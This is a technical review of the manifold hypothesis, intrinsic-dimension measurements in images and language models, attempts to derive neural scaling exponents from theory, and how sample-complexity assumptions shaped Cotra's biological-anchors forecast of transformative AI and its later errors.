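Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions, roughly one for each class. They doubted that images lie on a single connected surface, because such a surface has the same dimension everywhere, and drawing an 8 should involve more choices than drawing a 1.

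To test whether the classes are disconnected, Brown and colleagues used generative models that apply a continuous function to random noise. Such a model cannot produce two disconnected groups of images without also producing something in between. If the classes are disconnected, a separate model for each class should therefore do better than one model for everything, given the same total computation. They scored the models by how much their output differed from real images. Separate models lowered the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images into random groups made both scores worse, so the extra parameters do not explain the improvement.

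The results on the other collections are more mixed. On CIFAR-100, separate models did much worse (209.9 against 145.0), which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images per class. On SVHN, the random groups did slightly better than the classes, although a second type of model gave the expected result. Separate models might also help if narrow regions of rare images connected the classes, so the test doesn't strictly prove that the classes are disconnected.

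The evidence that dimension varies is stronger. Estimates differed widely between classes in every collection except SVHN, and by more than sampling error could explain. Combining such classes can produce a misleading estimate. Brown and colleagues generated two sets of dog pictures with estimated dimensions of 22 and 3. The estimate for the combined set was 5, because the estimator averages reciprocals and so gives lower-dimensional data more influence. A single estimate for ImageNet may likewise understate the dimension of its harder classes.

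A union of surfaces would still reduce the amount of data needed, by an amount that depends on the highest-dimensional surface. But dimension explains little of why some classes are harder to classify than others. Across the classes of CIFAR-100, its correlation with accuracy was between −0.24 and −0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy.

### Dimension inside trained networks

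Each layer of a network turns an image into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and the representations in each layer have their own intrinsic dimension. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) used TwoNN to follow this dimension through 14 networks trained on ImageNet, in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. For images of a single category, it typically rose to between 100 and 120 in the early layers and then fell steadily. In the last hidden layer, measured on about 2,000 training images from all categories, it ranged from about 12 for the most accurate network to 25 for AlexNet, the least accurate. The correlation between this last-layer dimension and test error was 0.94.

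That correlation comes from 14 networks in three related families, so other differences between old and new designs could explain it. But in control experiments, the dimension stayed nearly flat from layer to layer in an untrained network, and it grew in the later layers of a small network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels. A low final dimension therefore seems to result from successful learning, which makes it a poor premise for predicting whether learning will succeed.

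The rise in the early layers cannot be a real increase in dimension. Schulte and Rügamer point out that nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz functions, which increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can fold or flatten a surface but cannot raise its dimension, so if the true dimension were 100 in an early layer, it would have to be at least 100 in the original photographs. Ansuini and colleagues treat their estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. If those bounds are right, the photographs have more than twice the highest dimension that Pope and colleagues measured for ImageNet, and the minimax rate again requires at least 67 million times as much data to halve the error.

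Alternatively, the estimates may reflect only the largest differences between images. When Ansuini and colleagues changed the brightness of each MNIST image by a large random amount, the estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3, even though they had added a way for the images to vary. Brightness now dominated the distances between images, so the data looked almost like a line. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate far enough makes any surface appear one-dimensional. Real photographs also differ greatly in brightness and contrast. Early layers may remove these differences and reveal other variation already present, in which case estimates from raw pixels are too low.

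### Language models and their tokens

Measurements on language models show the same pattern. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated dimension peaked at about 19 to 22 in six models whose layers are 768 to 2,048 numbers wide. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) tested larger models, with layers more than 3,500 numbers wide, on samples of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The estimates were again far below the width and peaked in the middle layers.

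Schulte and Rügamer found a similar rise in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, and traced it to changes in the distances between representations. In the early layers, the representations of different passages moved apart, and their distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts. This brought the ratios between those distances closer to 1, which raised the estimated dimension. The estimates closely followed a simpler measure of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cautions that the various measures of dimension capture different properties and need not agree.

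Text poses a more basic problem because a vocabulary contains finitely many tokens, so the possible passages form a set of isolated points, which has dimension zero. An estimated dimension of 20 can only describe how those points are arranged at a particular scale.

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token, lie on a smooth surface. For each token, they counted how many others lay within a distance r. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the count grows like r^d, so plotting it against r on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope d. They rejected the hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly.

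They found 68 such tokens among GPT-2's 50,257, and between 33 and 54 in each of three larger models. Many were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. The threshold was a probability of one in a thousand, which would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 by chance without a correction for multiple tests. The smallest probabilities are stronger evidence, because they were below one in a million for every model even after allowing for multiple tests. The test assumes a minimum reach, so it does not exclude a very sharply curved surface.

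In the same data, the dimension depends heavily on the distance over which it is measured. The median dimension around GPT-2's tokens was 389 at short distances and 14 at longer ones. In Llemma, a language model for mathematics, it was 4,096 (the full width of the embedding) at short distances and 11 at longer ones. These figures don't directly measure how hard language is to learn, because the embeddings are themselves learned by the model, and language models learn from sequences of tokens.

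### Confirmed in advance or fitted afterwards

The consensus that Levina and Bickel described in 2004 was inferred from the success of methods that worked on high-dimensional data. Theorems implied that these methods should fail, so the data had to be simpler than they looked. Levina and Bickel also expected their estimator's bias in high dimensions to matter little, because they thought most interesting applications would have low dimension. The large measurements on image collections came after deep networks already performed well on many of them. In this broad form, the hypothesis was therefore fitted to results that were already known.

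Pope and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that lower dimension makes learning easier. The test was fair because they set the dimension of their generated images themselves, and dimension could have turned out to have no effect on how easily the networks learned. The result supports the claim, at least for images from one generator.

An estimate of dimension that keeps rising with sample size and never reaches a plateau would count against the hypothesis. So would a class of data that networks learn quickly although its dimension is provably high. The second finding would leave open whether photographs are low-dimensional, but it would show that fast learning does not depend on low dimension. Suzuki and Nitanda's theorem allows for such a case if the target barely changes in most directions.

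Fefferman and colleagues devised a formal test. For chosen values of d, V, τ and ε, it reports either that a suitable surface exists under slightly looser limits or that none exists under slightly stricter ones. The number of examples it needs does not depend on the number of pixels, but it grows exponentially with d. Doubling the sample squares the bound on the number of calculations. Robinson and colleagues say the test is unusable in practice because Fefferman's paper does not give the values of key constants.

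A forecaster can still use the hypothesis to dismiss any prediction of failure based on the number of pixels, because images clearly vary in far fewer ways than that number allows. But using it to predict how fast error will fall requires a value for d, and published estimates for CIFAR-10, one of the field's most studied datasets, range from 7 to 96.

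## Predicting scaling exponents from theory

A scaling exponent determines how much more data or computing power an improvement will take. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found exponents well below those in most of the theoretical work they surveyed. In that work, error falls like 1/√n or 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the exponent is 0.5 or 1. They trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large shares of each dataset. Error followed power laws, but with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, but about 20,000 times as much with 0.07.

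Part of the mismatch arises because the exponent of 0.5 describes a model of fixed size, while engineers change the model's size as they get more data. When Hestness and colleagues kept a translation network at one size, its error approached a floor with an exponent of 0.30 or 0.36, depending on the size. The exponent was 0.128 when they chose the best size for each amount of data. The minimax rate for smooth functions allows exponents this small if the target's effective dimension is high.

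Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures lowered the error without changing the exponent. Later experiments found exceptions, but where the pattern holds, the errors of modern networks differ only by constant factors, which theorems about rates leave out.

### Exponents for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings. Loss followed a separate power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance.

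| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 1,500 times |
| Computing power | 0.050 | 3% | 1 million times |

These formulas have no constant term, so they imply that loss can approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves must flatten before then, since no model can predict every word of a text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that adding a constant to a fit of six language models from the Pythia series nearly doubled the parameter exponent. They also refitted the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study and got a parameter exponent of 0.35, with a constant, or loss floor, of 1.82 nats per token. On that fit, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about seven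 times as many parameters. Adding parameters could never halve a total loss of 3 nats, because 1.5 nats is below the floor.

The gap between 0.35 and 0.076 comes partly from the constant and partly from the two studies using different data and counting parameters differently. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the best fit also shifts with the range of models included. A theorist who claims to predict the exponent therefore has to specify which fit the prediction is for.

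### Deriving an exponent of 4/d

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the parameter exponent from the intrinsic dimension of the data. The derivation starts like the one for the minimax rate. Cut a d-dimensional cube of inputs, with sides of length 1, into N small cubes of width s, so that N = s^(−d), and approximate a smooth target in each by a linear function. The squared error is then about s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

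loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

A ReLU network also computes a function made of linear pieces. The function can have many more pieces than the network has parameters, but the network cannot adjust them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan assume that N parameters fit a function about as well as N independent pieces would. The exponent is the same for the cross-entropy loss of language models, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the loss in proportion to the square of the error, though this loss falls toward the entropy of the text instead of toward zero.

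Setting 4/d equal to the measured 0.076 gives a d of about 53. Making the pieces half as wide in 53 dimensions takes 2⁵³ times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. Halving the loss takes the fourth root of that factor, or about 9,000 times as many parameters, in line with the table. On this argument, power laws can extend over such a wide range of sizes because, when d is large, even an enormous increase in parameters makes the pieces only slightly narrower.

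The estimated dimension of 53 is less reliable than it looks because it uses an exponent of 0.076, which came from a fit without a constant for the text's unpredictability. Under Sharma and Kaplan's derivation, the exponent should come from a fit that includes this constant. Using 0.35 instead would give a dimension of about 12.

Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, and the two should be equal for a generic target. A target with special structure could be easier to learn, and the loss would then fall faster.

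### Tests on artificial tasks, images and text

The most successful tests used artificial tasks. A "teacher" network with random weights computed an output from between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension d from the distances between neighboring points in the students' last hidden layer. Their estimates closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent, but were usually somewhat lower than the number of inputs they had chosen for the teacher.

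They also tested a case in which the exponent should exceed 4/d. If the target is a sum of functions of separate inputs, different parts of the network can learn each function, and the hardest function should determine the exponent. They combined a teacher of dimension 3 with one of dimension 5.3. The total dimension was roughly the sum of the two, but the exponent was close to that of the harder teacher alone. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in small networks without noise.

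The agreement was weaker on images. Simple convolutional networks of different widths fitted the formula well on CIFAR-10. But even the smallest did better on training images than on new ones, and Sharma and Kaplan did not know how large an error this caused in the exponent. The loss followed a power law less clearly on MNIST, SVHN and a collection of clothing images. Sharma and Kaplan also cite published results for stronger CIFAR-10 networks, whose exponent of about 0.5 and dimension of about 8 agree with the formula.

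On text, only the inequality held. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, compared with the 53 that the exponent implied. The first attention layer gave 50 to 80, but they declined to count this as a success because only the last layer contains everything the model uses to predict a token. They offered several possible reasons for the gap, including special structure in the data and an oversimplified theory. A forecaster who put a dimension of 90 into the formula would have predicted an exponent of 0.044 and expected halving the loss to take about 6 million times as many parameters, rather than the 9,100 times implied by the measured exponent.

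All three tests measured the dimension inside trained networks. It varied by only about 10% between students of different sizes, so a small network may be enough to estimate it. But someone who has trained several small networks can fit the exponent directly.

### Four regimes

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data and identified the conditions under which the older exponent of 1 is correct.

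| What grows | Conditions | Expected exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Far more examples than parameters | 1 |
| Width of the network | Network already very wide for its dataset | 1 |
| Data | Network much larger than its dataset | about 4/d |
| Parameters | Practically unlimited data | about 4/d |

In the first two regimes, which Bahri and colleagues call variance-limited, the network is already close to what it would become with infinite data or width. The remaining difference is random variation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n or 1/width. In the other two, which they call resolution-limited, extra data or parameters let the network represent finer detail in the target.

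The predicted exponents of 1 fitted the results well for many combinations of architecture, dataset and loss, but these experiments used either networks with about 1,000 parameters trained on much more data, or very wide networks trained on about 100 examples. Developers mostly work in the resolution-limited regimes, where the evidence is weaker. The exponents for networks trained to imitate a teacher network were close to 4/d, but Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship on standard image collections as "less clear". The exponent also rose with the network's width up to a point, even though the images and labels stayed the same.

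The bound proven for the resolution-limited regimes is much weaker than 4/d scaling. With n training examples on a d-dimensional surface, the training example nearest to a new input is about n^(−1/d) away. A function with a limited slope can change over that distance by at most an amount proportional to it, so the loss is at most of order n^(−1/d). The exponent of 4/d comes from a further argument about typical smooth functions. When d is 53, halving the proven bound takes 2⁵³, or about nine million billion, times as much data, while halving the loss estimated for typical functions takes about 10,000 times as much.

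Another difficulty is that classical theory predicts a data exponent slightly smaller than the parameter exponent, but the measured data exponent for language models is larger. With noisy labels and a target of smoothness 2, the minimax rate gives a data exponent of 4/(4 + d), compared with 4/d for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Sharma and Kaplan noted that the data exponent was larger in nearly all the published measurements.

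Bahri and colleagues tested whether the data exponent depends on the task or only on the inputs by merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories. The networks' performance changed with the number of categories, but the exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images did change it strongly. They concluded that networks mainly learn the structure of the images, regardless of the labels. The test supports this for closely related tasks, since a network that can distinguish maples from oaks has learned most of what it needs to recognize trees. Labels that cut across the original classes would have been a harder test.

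### Rival explanations

Several other mechanisms produce power laws. The oldest uses the spectrum of the data, the list of variances along separate directions, which also determines when overfitting is benign. If the ith largest variance is proportional to i^(−(1+a)) and a linear model with n examples learns roughly the first n directions, the remaining variances have a sum proportional to n^(−a), so a is the exponent. Bahri and colleagues show that this account can coincide with theirs, because a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface typically has a power-law spectrum with a proportional to 1/d. But the calculation requires fixed features, which ordinary networks do not have.

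In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn skills in discrete units, starting with the most useful. If the kth skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and a network has room for a number of skills proportional to its parameters N, the skills it hasn't learned contribute a loss proportional to N^(−a). The spectral account involves the same sum, so a good power-law fit doesn't favor either one. The exponents for data may be more informative. If the frequency of the kth skill is also proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the data exponent is a/(1 + a). For a = 0.076, this gives 0.071, again below the measured 0.095.

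Yizhou Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that power laws can come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features share directions and interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so interference shrinks like 1/m even if the features' frequencies follow no power law. If developers make networks deeper in proportion to their width, the parameter count grows like m³, which would make the exponent 1/3. That is close to the 0.35 in Barkeshli and colleagues' fit, but 4/d also equals 1/3 when d is 12.

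Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. They linked 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 connections and generated sequences by moving from point to point along them. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the correlations between them follow a power law, and sequences of separate symbols do not obviously lie on a smooth surface. The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws in both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Compared with the best exponential curves, the power-law fits had about 7 times less squared error for parameters and about 24 times less for data.

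They then moved gradually toward real language. The bigram model in the next table chooses each token using only the one before it. "Maximal update" is a rule for setting a network's initial weights and learning rates according to its width.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random paths between linked points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
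| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text, maximal update | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Real web text, standard settings | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The runs in the first five rows used maximal update. Their parameter exponent fell sharply as the text became more complex, but it was the same for real text as for text from a two-layer transformer. The training method may matter too, since the exponents in the last two rows differ on the same kind of text. The comparison is imperfect because the run with standard settings also used longer passages and larger batches. But if the method accounts for much of the difference, no theory based only on the data can predict the parameter exponent.

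Barkeshli and colleagues add that tuning the training method separately for each model size might in principle remove the power law in parameters. Small models often fail because training doesn't find a good solution, even though they could represent one.

### Exponents from the statistics of language

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to calculate an exponent for language models. It uses two measurable properties of text to predict the data exponent.

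The first property is how much a longer context helps. Let H(n) be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that can see the previous n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that H(n) falls toward its limit like n^(−γ). The second property is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. For each distance n, they count how often every pair of tokens occurs n positions apart and subtract the frequency expected if the tokens were independent. The strongest correlation in the resulting table falls like n^(−β).

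The argument then has three steps:

1. With D training tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A real correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than that, so the longest useful context is about D^(1/(2β)) tokens.
2. A good network quickly learns to use everything within that distance. Its loss is therefore close to H(n) at the longest useful n.
3. Substituting D^(1/(2β)) for n in n^(−γ) gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

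They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Growth in data to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 33–56 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 65–390 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on increasing amounts of each dataset and fitted exponents to the results. The fitted and predicted ranges overlapped for all eight points of the WikiText curve and for up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should have the same shape once rescaled using γ and β, and they nearly did. This test is demanding because a wrong value of either exponent would have spread the curves apart.

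This is stronger evidence than a match with an adjustable dimension, but even with "no free parameters", the prediction requires a trained model as well as the text. Counting pairs of tokens gives β, but γ comes from the losses of a model trained on the largest available amount of the same text. Several architectures gave similar values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The rescaling also multiplies the loss by n^γ, which treats the limit of H(n), a constant, as negligible. Given what Barkeshli and colleagues found about missing constants, a fit that included the limit might raise both γ and the measured exponents.

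Step 2 depends on the architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, so these should have worse exponents than deep networks. They expect many deep architectures to share an exponent and differ only by constant factors, as Hestness and colleagues had observed. But they mention artificial languages on which convolutional networks learn faster than the theory allows, so a better architecture might improve the exponent for real text too.

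The longest useful context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory applies to commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at a time.

### The case for average-case theory

Simon and colleagues describe the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress but conclude that no framework yet predicts scaling exponents robustly. They list this problem among ten open directions for the field and consider predicting the exponents from first principles a decisive test of any theory of scaling.

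Simon and colleagues think a successful theory of deep learning will resemble physics more than classical learning theory. They call it "learning mechanics" and want it to predict average behavior accurately, even where rigorous worst-case bounds are unavailable. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule or allowing for every possible arrangement of molecules. Similarly, Simon and colleagues expect the theory to describe aggregate quantities, such as loss, and to depend on the particular structure of natural data. A worst-case bound must also hold for data without that structure, which is why Bahri and colleagues' proven exponent is so much smaller than their estimate.

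One of their examples concerns the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that computed each step from the whole training set, the largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and stayed close to it, and a single measurement could contradict the prediction that it will do so.

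Simon and colleagues also address the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that modern networks are recent, that experiments on them are easy to run, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. This is a reason to keep trying, but forecasters can't infer from it when a theory will arrive. Others object that large language models are too complex to understand from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account is far off but argue that theories of individual parts are already useful. For example, maximal update parameterization lets engineers tune a learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one.

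A third objection is that the field needs a theory of data, not of networks. They answer that it needs both, and the work on exponents supports this, since Cagnetta and colleagues' formula combines properties of text with an assumption about how networks learn. Another objection is that a model's high-level behavior is what matters. They reply that researchers will have to study models at several levels, and they accept that theirs is the furthest from a model's capabilities and goals. The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think AI is more likely to make the breakthroughs with human experts than alone, but this is a forecast about AI, and their theory offers no support for it.

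### Where a theory could improve on a fitted curve

A developer can estimate the exponent for a familiar kind of data by training a series of small models and fitting a curve. On current evidence, this is more reliable than any of the theories. Even the best theory leaves a sixfold range for how much more Wikipedia text it would take to halve the excess loss.

A theory would be more valuable if it could predict a change in the slope, which a fitted curve cannot do. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies such a change for WikiText, where correlations between tokens fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond it. They used the first rate because their experiments stayed within that distance. If the theory is right and γ stays the same, the data exponent should change once a model has enough text to use longer contexts. With β at 0.94, the useful context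 doubles whenever the data grow about 3.7-fold, so the test would not require a commercial-scale model. Researchers could publish the new exponent before training begins, and a match would then be much better evidence than agreement with a slope they had already measured.

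## Sample-complexity and loss arguments inside AI timeline forecasts

A scaling law relates a model's loss to data and computing power, but a government planning for advanced AI needs to know when to expect it. Two well-known forecasts tried to derive dates from scaling laws. The first estimated how much training data a model as powerful as the human brain would need. The second estimated how low a model's loss must be before its writing passes for a person's.

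### A formula for training compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method treats the brain as a guide to how much computation such a model needs. Its main formula is

training compute = F × H × KP^α.

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second, which for a language model is about three or four words of reading. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The last term, KP^α, is the sample complexity, the number of such stretches of experience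 that training requires. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants.

Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and allowed ten times as many for a model built with 2020 methods, so F is 10¹⁶. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and a model might run between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second. Dividing F by both figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. The central estimate for P, the number of parameters, is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

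One example in Cotra's report is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. Cotra assumed 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. The model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion, hour-long data points. Training it takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 6.5 × 10¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁵, operations, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. Cotra thought the price explained why nobody had trained such a model.

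Cotra considered three ranges of H for the transformative model. The last column of the table gives the implied number of data points, which is the median compute divided by both F and the median horizon.

| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute | Implied data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
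| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The last column varies by a factor of ten because the totals are rounded medians of wide probability distributions. It would be constant if the totals were products of central values.

Cotra called the horizon length, H, the biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods. A shorter horizon might be enough because human overseers can reward good steps long before the final result is known, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes.

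Alternatively, training may need many short examples and progressively fewer long ones. Suppose a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next horizon, which is ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody has measured q for a transformative model, and choosing 0.2 instead of 0.8 multiplies the estimated compute by about 150,000.

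### What theory and experiments said about the data

Many theorems imply that the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which means a scaling exponent α of 1. The VC bound is an example, because capacity grows with the number of weights. Cotra used this as a weak starting point and adjusted it based on experiments. Kaplan and colleagues' results on language models implied an α of 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure. Hestness and colleagues' results implied 1.39, but Cotra gave them less weight because they concerned how much data a model of a given size can still overfit, rather than how much it needs to reach a target accuracy. Cotra's median estimate of α was 0.8.

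The random-label experiments support that caution, so the worst-case theorem deserved little influence over the estimate.

The exponent matters because the forecast extrapolates so far. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the transformative model would have about 1,700 times as many. That model would need 16 times as many data points as GPT-3 if α is 0.37, but about 31,000 times as many if α is 1.39. The published estimates of α therefore left the compute uncertain by a factor of about 2,000. Cotra's range for H covers a factor of a billion, and the theorems behind α do not determine H.

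### Twenty tokens per parameter

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised the data requirement for language models. They used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of computing power, and all three implied that the largest models of the day should have been much smaller and trained for longer. According to *Chinchilla scaling*, Epoch AI's attempt to replicate the work, Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

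The proportional rule matches the theorems with α = 1, but it has a different origin. Suppose the loss above its floor is A/N^a + B/D^b for N parameters and D tokens. Training takes about 6ND operations, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to learn from it. For fixed ND, the loss is lowest when aA/N^a = bB/D^b, which makes D proportional to N^(a/b). With Kaplan and colleagues' exponents of 0.076 and 0.095, a/b is 0.8, the same as Cotra's median. When the two exponents are equal, a/b is 1 and D is proportional to N. The rule therefore depends on the two measured exponents and the amount of compute training requires, not on capacity.

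Applying the rule to Cotra's central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters gives 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Training would then take 6 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × (6 × 10¹⁵), or about 10³¹, operations, which equals the short-horizon median. Counting in subjective seconds gives a similar answer. At about three tokens per second, the reading speed Cotra used to compare GPT-3 with a person, 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens take 2 × 10¹⁵ subjective seconds. At 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, training would take 2 × 10³¹ operations.

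The agreement depends on counting each token as a data point. If the model instead needs 20 stretches of experience per parameter, each lasting 32 seconds (the short-horizon median), training takes about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, nearly 200 times Cotra's figure. An experiment on next-token prediction cannot show which count is right for a model that learns from the results of its actions.

Commenters on *Training compute-optimal large language models*, a LessWrong discussion of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, noticed that raising α from 0.8 to 1 delays the forecast by a few years, because a model 100,000 times larger than current ones then needs ten times more compute than Cotra estimated. This is odd because Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to reach any given loss with less compute, which should bring powerful AI closer. The forecast moves the wrong way because it uses a fixed parameter count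 based on the brain, and learning to do more with smaller models does not let developers train a model of that size sooner.

### The error in the forecast

The data formula was only part of the model. Cotra gave the three horizons a combined weight of 65%, and gave another 10% to a version with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor, based on the computation a brain performs while growing up, had a median of 10²⁸ operations and got 5%. The evolution anchor, based on the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, had a median of 10⁴¹ and got 10%. The last 10% covered the possibility that all of these were too low.

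Cotra projected three trends to turn compute estimates into dates. As Epoch AI summarizes them, the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The median date for transformative AI was 2052, with an 8% chance that it would arrive before 2030.

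By 2026 many forecasters expected transformative AI much sooner than Cotra's model had predicted. Scott Alexander examined the difference in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten that February. He relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who had checked the assumptions of Cotra's model and of a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI. The models had expected effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between predicted and actual growth.

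Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of six image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this because researchers can directly optimize a benchmark but not a transformative model that nobody has trained. Even without that adjustment, the estimate would have been far too low. Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more easy gains remain, and that matching AlexNet was by then an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged that this component had received the least research.

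The next table compares errors in different parts of the model. It starts from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and assumes effective compute grows at a constant rate.

| Requirement | Years after GPT-3 at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (10³¹) | 13 | 7 |
| Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | 20 | 11 |
| Medium horizon, ten times more data | 22 | 12 |
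| Long horizon (10³⁸) | 26 | 14 |

Cotra expected growth to slow, so the actual forecast has later dates than the middle column. Still, the table shows why the sample-complexity term caused so little error. One or two years of growth make up for a tenfold error in the amount of data, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds every year and here moves the medium-horizon date by nine years.

Alexander argues that the choice of horizon also mattered little, since the forecast spans about twelve orders of magnitude, but the table only partly supports this. Choosing the long horizon over the short one adds 13 years at the slower growth rate, more than the error in growth does. The horizon caused little error because Cotra averaged over all three, and the average fell near the medium one, which Alexander considers the most plausible.

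None of this confirms that K, α or H was right. Crox could compare growth rates with records of spending and chip prices, but nobody can count the data points used to train a transformative model before one exists. Only the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute, has been tested so far. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute passed that anchor's median in about 2024 without a new industrial revolution. At the same rate, it will reach the short-horizon median in about 2027.

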